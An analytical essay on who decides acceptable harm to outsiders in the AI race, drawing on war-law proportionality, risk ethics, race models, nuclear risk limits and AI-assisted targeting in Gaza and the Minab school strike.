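# Who decides what collateral damage is acceptable in the race for AI dominance

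## What collateral damage means in a technology race

Collateral damage is foreseeable but unintended harm to people or property outside a contest. The phrase comes from war. If a pilot bombs an arms depot and the blast also kills a family in the next building, the family's deaths are collateral damage. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and so are governments, above all those of the United States and China. Their competition similarly imposes harms and risks on third parties, people who neither took part in the decision nor agreed to it. A third party may live near a building that an AI system has selected as a target, or next door to a data centre. If AI escaping human control is a real danger, nearly everyone is a third party.

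Someone decides how much collateral damage is acceptable, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. Often the company or ministry that expects to gain makes that decision. It usually defends its choice with the race argument, which holds that the public must accept a harm or a risk because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Judging that argument requires a rule for weighing harm to outsiders, and the law of war already has one.

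### The rule for civilians in war

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule appears in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Lawyers generally agree that it is also part of customary law, so it binds even states that never ratified the Protocol.

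*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) breaks the proportionality judgement into steps. The commander identifies the harms from the attack that a reasonable person could foresee, gives them a weight, and compares it with the weight of the military gain. Disease counts as injury, and damage to the natural environment counts as damage to civilian objects. A commander who finds that an attack will break the rule must cancel or suspend it. In the report of an expert meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls "collateral damage" a euphemism and says such harm can be lawful only if it is proportionate and the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it.

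The treaty gives no number for "excessive". Gillard calls the standard wide but not indeterminate, and there is little agreement beyond that. Wright (2012) proposed a test that combines the commander's own view with an objective one, and a seven-step method for choosing targets. Armed forces often fill the gap with policies such as casualty cut-offs, which require higher approval for a strike, or forbid it, when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number.

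### What the term loses in peacetime

Economists call harm of this kind an externality. It falls on people outside the activity that causes it, so those who run the activity don't take it into account. Factory smoke is the textbook case. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, a gap he calls the hazard externality.

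The military and civilian terms differ in what they permit. The proportionality rule permits attacks that are expected to kill bystanders because they happen in war. Outside war, as Gillard points out, human rights law lets the police use lethal force only where it is absolutely necessary for a legitimate aim, and then only in strict proportion to that aim. Someone who describes the side effects of a commercial product launch as collateral damage is therefore applying a wartime standard in peacetime. The rule also requires the harm to be weighed against a concrete and direct military advantage, such as the loss of the depot. "Staying ahead in AI" is neither concrete nor direct, and much of its value lies in keeping somebody else from having the lead.

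The economists' term, "externality," leaves out the duty to limit harm. A military commander must take precautions and call off an unlawful attack. Calling a factory's smoke an externality identifies a cost that somebody could measure and tax, but the factory may well keep polluting after it is taxed.

### Three ways of weighing harm to third parties

One way to decide whether a risk is acceptable is to multiply each possible harm and benefit by its probability, add up each side, and go ahead if the benefits are larger, whoever gets them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes this as the dominant approach in professional risk analysis and grants that it works well for some questions. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, the compulsory rule will almost certainly save about 100 people a year, because chance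 evens out over so many accidents. With a single rare event, such as a nuclear war, there are too few cases for that to happen.

Hansson's main objection is that adding up expected harms and benefits ignores what is fair to each person. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who then has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 10. Perhaps the manager should send him, but Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse to, out of fairness to the repairman. Adding up harms and benefits would also permit a factory that makes a whole country slightly richer to put all its health risks on the people next door.

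A second way is to ask whether those people agreed or were compensated. Hansson thinks everyone has a right, at least at first sight, not to have others expose them to risk. It is hard to say how far this right extends. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Hansson quotes, asked in 1974 how small a chance of wrongful harm can be and still wrong the person who faces it. If any chance does, nobody may drive a car through a town where other people live. Requiring each person's consent would create what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates", in which every resident could veto every driver and every driver could veto the residents' coal stoves.

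One can compensate people for harm without asking them first, but only if someone can identify the victims. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the leukaemia rate among 1,000 people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About fifteen fall ill, ten of them would have done so anyway, and no doctor can tell which ten. Compensation also requires a victim who is alive to receive the money and someone who can afford to pay it, and a large enough AI disaster might leave neither.

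Hansson proposes a revised version of consent. He first allows risks that people impose on each other for mutual benefit, as drivers do. He then extends this to less direct exchanges, in which I live near the factory that makes your goods and you live near the one that makes mine. He also requires fairness, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class that is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. On this view, a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who faces it. This seems to me to avoid the stalemate problem, but it depends heavily on what counts as equitable, and somebody has to judge that for each system.

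A third way is to set a limit that no benefit may override. This limit, called a risk threshold, is a stated probability and severity of harm beyond which an activity may not go ahead. Nuclear regulators use two such thresholds, called tolerability limits. Because AI developers cannot measure the probability of harm, they often use a capability threshold instead, which is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt.

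The main objection to limits on risk is that nobody can say what they are based on. Nozick observed that a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a violation of rights has no way to pick a probability too small to matter. Hansson reports that the most common proposed limits for deadly risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, but he notes that people accepting a risk does not make it acceptable. Such limits are also hard to check, because studies of common fatal diseases can miss an added lifetime risk of 1 in 100. A regulator therefore cannot confirm by counting deaths that an activity stays under the limit.

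Limits also work less well when many actors each take a small risk, because the risks add up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a reactor component will fail catastrophically on a given day. With many components in many reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. In a race, if five developers each stay just under a 10% limit and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes the disaster is about 41%.

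All three methods leave open who applies them. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests identifying who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. In an AI race, the troubling combination is that the people who decide also benefit, while most of those exposed to the risk have no part in the decision. This raises the question of legitimacy, which is the right, and not just the power, to make a decision that binds others. Philosophers disagree about where that right comes from.

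### How a race changes the sums

Suppose a developer gains 10 by launching first, and the launch has a 20% chance of causing harm of 100, of which the developer would bear a tenth. Its own expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2. That is well below 10, so it launches. The expected cost to everyone is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so on average the launch leaves the world worse off by 10. (If customers gain too, their benefit belongs in the sum and shrinks the loss.)

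The probability of harm hardly matters to this developer. Its expected loss is 5 at a 50% risk and 9 at a 90% risk, and it launches in both cases. Someone who counted all the harm would stop the launch at any risk above 10%. For the developer to hesitate at 20%, the law would have to make it liable for half of the harm.

Only the word "first" in the example depends on there being a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its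 "enmity" e, so a team doesn't care who wins if e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also adds danger in the cases it would have won anyway, which is ε/n for n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. This chance rises with more teams or more enmity, and falls as capability matters more relative to corner-cutting.

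Knowledge changes the result. The formulas for the three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability ceiling (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

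Disaster is never more likely when teams don't know the scores than when they do. If every team can see all the scores, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own score, the weak teams are the ones that gamble. Adding teams can then reduce the risk, although it usually increases it. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum score of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams but only about 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is seldom weak.

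This model has no bystanders. The teams cut safety even though a disaster would destroy everything they value, so the problem does not depend on callousness towards outsiders. Adding third parties whose losses no team counts would widen the gap between the level of safety the teams choose and the level everyone else would want.

Gan's newer model concerns speed and holds safety effort fixed. Labs share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger, which Gan measures as cumulative hazard (a total of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe). Under a common rule for all labs, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.0025. When three labs race, each requires a reduction of at least about 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, only 0.005 from the hazard externality,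 and the rest from impatience. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

Those percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed. The direction of the effects is better supported than their size.

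The two models seem to clash on information because they cover very different policies. In the 2013 model, teams learn how far ahead their rivals are but keep their own capabilities. Gan finds that full openness slows the race to the pace it would have under a common rule. In that ideal case, every lab publishes its findings at once, so no lab can be ahead.

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player game in which unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe moves. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the same pressure in government, where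 officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### "If we do not, they will"

A developer can concede all of this and still say that its restraint would protect nobody, because a rival would launch anyway. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, and Parfit gives it some support. Suppose I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and I know that someone else will save the life. I should save the arm, because what counts is the difference my act makes. The concept of marginal risk, which is the risk an action adds to a chosen baseline such as what rivals have already released, rests on the same reasoning.

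Parfit considered a case in which two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, neither gunman does wrong, because the victim would have died anyway. Parfit found that absurd. In 1984 he answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms no one by itself. He took the group responsible to be the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which includes both gunmen but not a passer-by. On this account, if two labs each release a system sufficient to cause the same disaster, neither can excuse itself by saying the other would have caused it anyway.

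Parfit later withdrew the appeal to joint effects. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he instead judged each agent by the expected effects of that agent's own act. This view is only slightly more favorable to the replaceability argument. Parfit held that when restraint cannot make things worse, it is the right choice if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will also hold back. It may be a pointless sacrifice only if there is no such chance.

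In the worked example, suppose that only one developer will launch and that the rival's system is exactly as risky as ours. The world loses 10 on average if either launches and nothing if both hold back. Restraint is then never worse for the world, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will also hold back. Now suppose the rival is more careless, and its system has a 30% chance of disaster. The world loses 20 on average if the rival launches and 10 if we do, so restraint is better only if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too. This is the defensible form of the race argument, but it depends on how careless the rival is and how determined it is to launch, and the developer has a strong incentive to misjudge both in its own favour.

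The argument that "they will do it anyway" also depends on one launch replacing the other. If both developers launch, each with an independent 20% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 36%. The second launch adds 16 percentage points of risk that the argument does not justify.

A rival's determination also depends on what others do. Parfit considers gunmen who agree beforehand that both will shoot. When they agree, the victim's death is not yet settled, and each man's agreement makes the other more likely to fire. Competing labs have made no such pact, but each cites the other's speed as its reason to hurry. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that once a state takes this into account along with the dangers of haste, racing is not even in its own interest. They are responding to those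 who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best move whatever the other side does.

In Gan's baseline, a rival does not react at all to a small step back by one lab, and a large step slows it only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. That is a fair objection to restraint alone, but "if we do not, they will" leaves out the option of persuading rivals to slow down too. Parfit wrote in 1984 that someone who has made the best choice open to him, given what others do, may still have failed to do what he ought if he could have persuaded the group to do better. His later retraction does not remove this duty, because trying to persuade a rival is itself a single act with its own effects.

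## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power: how public limits on risk were set

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb also believed they were in a race, against Germany. In 1942 a few of them wondered whether the bomb might destroy the world.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting of about eight physicists at Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the next layer of air react too, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division, recalled what followed in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.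 Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski and colleagues later made a fuller calculation, written up in 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the more dangerous value. The losses were still larger at every temperature, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they allowed a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and that they wanted further work. They gave no figure for the chance of disaster.

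The three-in-a-million figure that people now quote comes from a 1959 magazine interview. The novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of global catastrophe was higher than that, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent thinks Compton probably did say this, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless, but he cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the number.

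Bethe disputed the story but gave different explanations. After an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived it in 1975, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than in Buck's account.

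The attribution therefore rests on one interview, given 14 years after the first bomb test. The interview is fair evidence of what Compton told Buck, but it does little to show that anyone applied such a limit during the war.

Three in a million would have been a lax limit. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it would have allowed an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, without counting future generations. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation protection, the risk of global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

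A very low risk estimate is also reliable only if the calculation is right. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) splits the chance of disaster between cases where the safety argument is sound and cases where it is flawed. Suppose a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit.

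### Fallout and the people downwind

The bomb did not ignite the air, but tests spread fallout, radioactive material that drifts downwind and settles. The United States conducted nearly 200 atmospheric tests from 1945 to 1962, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* guide. A hundred of them took place at the Nevada Test Site, about 65 miles north of Las Vegas (Congressional Research Service, *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)*, 2026). Fallout reached farms and towns in Nevada, Utah, Arizona and beyond. Soldiers and workers at the test sites were close to the explosions, and tens of thousands of other people mined and processed the uranium.

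The government could foresee the danger of fallout. Reines, in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, reviewed the evidence on fallout for Los Alamos to judge whether tests, apparently on American soil, were feasible given their possible effect on "American lives, well-being, and property". But predictions of a bomb's yield could be badly wrong. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the time, describes a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954 that released about 15 megatons, when its designers had expected four to six. The account says fallout had by then poisoned several hundred people.

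The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the tests, told people downwind that they were safe, though the evidence here on its exact words is thin. *Congress restores ‘Downwinder’ funds, expands eligibility* quotes a recent proclamation in which the county supervisors of Yavapai, Arizona, refer to the AEC's "assurances", but the supervisors speak for the injured side and were writing decades later. The AEC's secrecy is easier to show. The public learned only after the 1954 accident that the AEC had already set off three hydrogen explosions.

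The AEC also regulated nuclear safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it the power to make rules that would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that Congress left the AEC to decide what "adequate" meant. Because the AEC wanted the tests to continue, it had reason to play down their dangers.

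After 1962, test-site workers and local residents sued, and the courts dismissed their cases. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990, 28 years after the last atmospheric test in Nevada. According to the Justice Department, claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused their illness. People who lived in the path of the fallout, whom the law calls "downwinders", must show that they were in a listed area for long enough and later developed a listed cancer. This avoids the problem in Hansson's leukaemia example, where the victims cannot be identified. But the program also pays some people who would have fallen ill anyway and refuses others who lived just outside a listed area.

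Under the rules before 2025, the government paid 27,312 downwinders about $50,000 each and turned down 5,311, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026). The program lapsed in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised the downwinders' payment to $100,000. It also expanded the listed areas, which now include all of New Mexico, where the first bomb exploded in 1945. The new rules also made people who lived near certain sites contaminated by the bomb project's waste eligible.

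By November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had received over 67,000 claims since the revival, approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion. A department official described the recipients as people "subject to increased risk of disease to serve the national security interests" of the country, and so came close to conceding that the government had made them bear the health risks of its part in an arms race.

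Downwinders still have limited recourse. They get a single payment, not adjusted for the cost of living, and no medical benefits. The Justice Department decides each claim and appoints the officer who hears appeals. Claims must arrive by the end of 2027, a deadline that Stone (2025) criticises for leaving survivors unsure whether Congress will renew the program again. Rep. Moylan's office (2026), which is promoting a bill to widen the program, argues that it still excludes exposed communities.

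### The American safety goals

Civil nuclear power began under the same agency, but its risk limits developed differently. The AEC approved early reactors without saying how much risk was too much. Engineers had too little operating experience to calculate the probability of an accident, so they assumed severe accidents could happen and built several layers of protection against them. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced the first method for calculating the overall risk of an American power reactor.

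Congress had split up the AEC the year before and given the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) what the agency calls "only one mission", to adequately protect the public and the environment from the risks of civilian nuclear energy. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, a presidential commission urged the NRC to spell out its safety objectives, and the NRC's own advisory committee called for numerical goals.

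The committee published a trial version in 1980 that compared reactors with coal plants. It estimated that pollution from coal plants would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. If a plant already met the other limits, its owner would have to spend up to $1 million to avert each further cancer death and up to $5 million to avert each early death.

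The NRC adopted its final goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Kadak (2008), in a lecture at MIT, gives the resulting figures, which imply that other accidents kill about 1 American in 2,000 each year and cancer about 1 in 500. One-thousandth of those risks is 1 in 2 million for an accident and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Someone living within a mile of a plant that barely met both goals would have a 1 in 400,000 chance of dying from it each year, or about 1 in 5,700 over 70 years.

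If 100,000 people lived within ten miles of a plant, the NRC's cancer goal would allow one extra death among them every five years. About 1,000 of them would die of cancer from other causes in that time, so death counts could not reveal the extra one. The NRC therefore has to rely on calculations of how plants might fail, which critics dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gave the industry's studies a failing grade.

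The goals are a policy, not a regulation, although they have shaped the NRC's decisions. They also count only deaths, which leaves out most of the economic cost of an accident like Chernobyl. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that the 1986 accident cost the Soviet Union more than three times the economic benefit of all its other reactors from 1954 to 1990.

### The British tolerability limits

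In Britain, a public inquiry prompted the regulator to publish its limits. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) say what level of risk was tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could debate it. The HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. In it, the HSE held that the final judgement belonged to "the people who have to bear the risks", not just to experts.

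The HSE set two risk thresholds. It will not tolerate a risk above the upper one in ordinary circumstances. It considers a risk below the lower one broadly acceptable and does not ask for further spending to reduce it. An operator must make any risk between the two as low as reasonably practicable, taking account of the cost of further reductions.

The HSE started from risks that people already ran. Few large groups of British workers faced a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000, so it took that as the upper limit for workers. It set the limit for the public ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower line, 1 in 1,000,000, is about the risk of being electrocuted at home. Hansson's objection that a risk is not acceptable just because people live with it applies here. The HSE partly answered it by distinguishing "tolerable"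 from "acceptable". It defined tolerating a risk as living with it in return for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will keep trying to reduce it.

| Limit or goal | Whom or what it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| US goal, accidents | Average person within 1 mile | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| US goal, cancer | Average person within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 |
| British upper line, workers | Any worker | 1 in 1,000 |
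| British upper line, public | Any member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| British benchmark, new nuclear stations | Any member of the public | 1 in 100,000 |
| British lower line | Any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The NRC's figures are goals for the risk to the average person living near a plant, whereas the British upper limit is the most risk that any member of the public should face from a large plant. The American goals look much stricter, but the HSE expected most plants to pose far less risk than its upper limit allowed.

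The HSE also considered disasters that harm society as a whole. It inferred that people might tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major disaster, based on the standards for the Thames flood barrier and a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island. It added that society could reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, because society had some choice about whether to accept it.

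### What made public limits possible

Public limits became possible partly because regulators were no longer responsible for the industry's success. The NRC had no duty to promote reactors. Industry nominated some members of the commission that oversaw the HSE, but the law barred that commission from interfering in licensing decisions. Frontier AI mostly lacks this separation, since developers write their own limits on catastrophic risk, and critics say these have displaced public limits.

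Inquiries gave outsiders a chance to challenge the numbers. After a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, Michael Barnes suggested limiting the risk to the public to 1 in 100,000. The HSE adopted this limit as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because it thought they could already meet it. Participation was modest. A minister told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the first version of the HSE's document (Hansard, 1988). Still, the inquiries took place before construction, and the inspectors did not work for the builder. No comparable inquiry routinely examines a frontier model before its developer trains it.

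AI also lacks measurable failure rates. Engineers can test valves and pumps, record how often they fail, and combine the results into an estimate for a whole reactor. In 1988 the HSE calculated the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million, but allowed that it could be up to ten times higher because of factors it could not quantify. For an AI system that might escape human control, unquantified factors make up most of the estimate. Experts often guess that the chance of AI catastrophe is 1% or more, far above any line in the table, but they have no record of component failures to support these guesses.

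That is a reason to distrust precise estimates of AI risk, but it is weak grounds for having no regulator. The AEC's weakness was that it also promoted nuclear power, but it required containment and several layers of protection for nearly two decades before anyone could calculate a reactor's overall risk.

A larger gap in the nuclear precedent is that the limits in the table cover civil plants, and the NRC's mission extends only to civilian uses. The United States went on testing nuclear weapons, mostly underground, until 1992. Regulators set public limits for civilian nuclear power, where no rival country was threatening to get ahead. AI companies, by contrast, sell the same models to businesses and armed forces.

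## Civilian deaths in AI-assisted air strikes in Gaza and Iran

Some armed forces set their own limits on how many civilian deaths they will accept, and they usually keep these limits secret. A limit normally applies to each strike separately. AI systems now help armies find targets much faster, so a limit that once allowed hundreds of deaths in total can allow thousands.

### From a legal rule to a number

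The proportionality rule sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths. To apply it, American planners first estimate the likely harm to civilians, using a method from a standing instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They confirm what the target is, check it against a list of protected places, and mark out the area in which the chosen weapon could hurt people. If civilian buildings lie inside that area, they look for a smaller bomb or a different angle of attack. If some danger remains, they estimate the deaths from tables of how many people usually occupy that kind of building by day and by night.

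Suppose 40 people live in a block of flats beside a weapons store, and planners expect the blast to kill a quarter of those at home. They would estimate 10 deaths at night, when everyone is in, and three at midday, when 12 people are. If the casualty cut-off is five, the officer on duty may approve the midday strike but must ask a superior about the night one. The cut-off only determines who decides, so a strike below it can still be illegal, as it would be if it killed three people to destroy a single rifle.

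The estimate of civilian casualties is only as accurate as the planners' knowledge of what each building is. Planners do not count soldiers in a barracks as civilians, so if their records list a school as a barracks, the estimate leaves out the children inside.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them, The New York Times reported that July. The rule made Rumsfeld responsible for the strikes likely to kill the most civilians, but it does not seem to have stopped any. Human Rights Watch later found that none of the 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed its intended target.

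American limits later became stricter, then looser again. USA Today reported in 2016 that, in some areas, officers in the campaign against Islamic State could approve strikes they expected to kill up to 10 civilians. In 2018 the Pentagon reportedly dropped the cut-off for expected civilian deaths from its general targeting doctrine, leaving the limit to commanders and the rules of each operation. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports, citing current and former officials, that since 2025 the Trump administration has let lower-ranking officers authorize lethal force and has widened the categories of target.

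### Israel's limits after October 2023

On 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli high command authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes on ordinary fighters that endangered up to 20 civilians. The New York Times reported this in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to choose, approve or attack targets. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only when they expected no civilians to be hurt.

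| Armed force and period | Civilians an officer could expect to kill or endanger in one strike |
|---|---|
| United States, Iraq, 2003 | Up to 30 without the defense secretary's approval |
| United States, against Islamic State, 2016 | Up to 10 in some areas |
| Israel, Gaza, before October 2023 | Often none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
| Israel, Gaza, from 7 October 2023, ordinary fighters | Up to 20 |
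| Israel, Gaza, from 7 October 2023, senior commanders | More than 100 in a few cases, if senior leaders approved |

The newspaper also found that an order of 8 October capped the number of civilians that strikes across Gaza could endanger at 500 a day in total, but the high command lifted this cap two days later. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told the newspaper that officers might have treated the cap as a quota. In November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

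+972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, had described the software behind many of these strikes in April 2024. Its reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked about 37,000 of them as suspected militants. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, where his family often was too. A third system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike.

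The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the army's own sample had shown the system to be wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had little or no connection to an armed group. The officers said the limit was 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

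The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said that analysts must verify each target independently and that officers assess each strike for proportionality. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had followed the law in a war against an enemy that hides among civilians.

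The change in the limits is better supported than the claims about Lavender's error rate and the 20-second checks. The two investigations agree closely on the figure of 20, The New York Times also drew on military records, and the military concedes that it changed its rules. The other claims come from a few unnamed officers, whom the military contradicts. Those officers had little obvious reason to invent a story that reflects badly on themselves, but they may have generalized from their own units.

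A limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike barely restricts the total. If the army had attacked each of the 37,000 people separately and killed 20 civilians each time, it would have killed 740,000, about a third of Gaza's population, without exceeding the limit. The actual toll was far lower, but for reasons other than the limit. Families in Gaza had no say in setting the limit, and Israeli law exempts the state from paying damages for acts of war.

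### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that fifteen of the children were six years old.

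Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156 deaths, and Iranian state media gave 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* also reports 168 as the total, while KEYT, an American television station, reports 168 children and 14 adults. The UN mission's figure is the most reliable because outside investigators produced it and it differs by only one from the prosecutor's.

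The evidence points to the United States as responsible for the strike on the school. Several Tomahawk missiles hit the school, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, and the United States is the only country in the war known to fire them. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the operation, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The US government has still not directly accepted responsibility.

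The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes what Bloomberg learned from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts noticed the change, but nobody entered it in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

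One analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but nobody in the targeting process saw the note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Officers are also supposed to check old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer images, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and for years had given a lower priority to Iran's navy, to which the database assigned the site.

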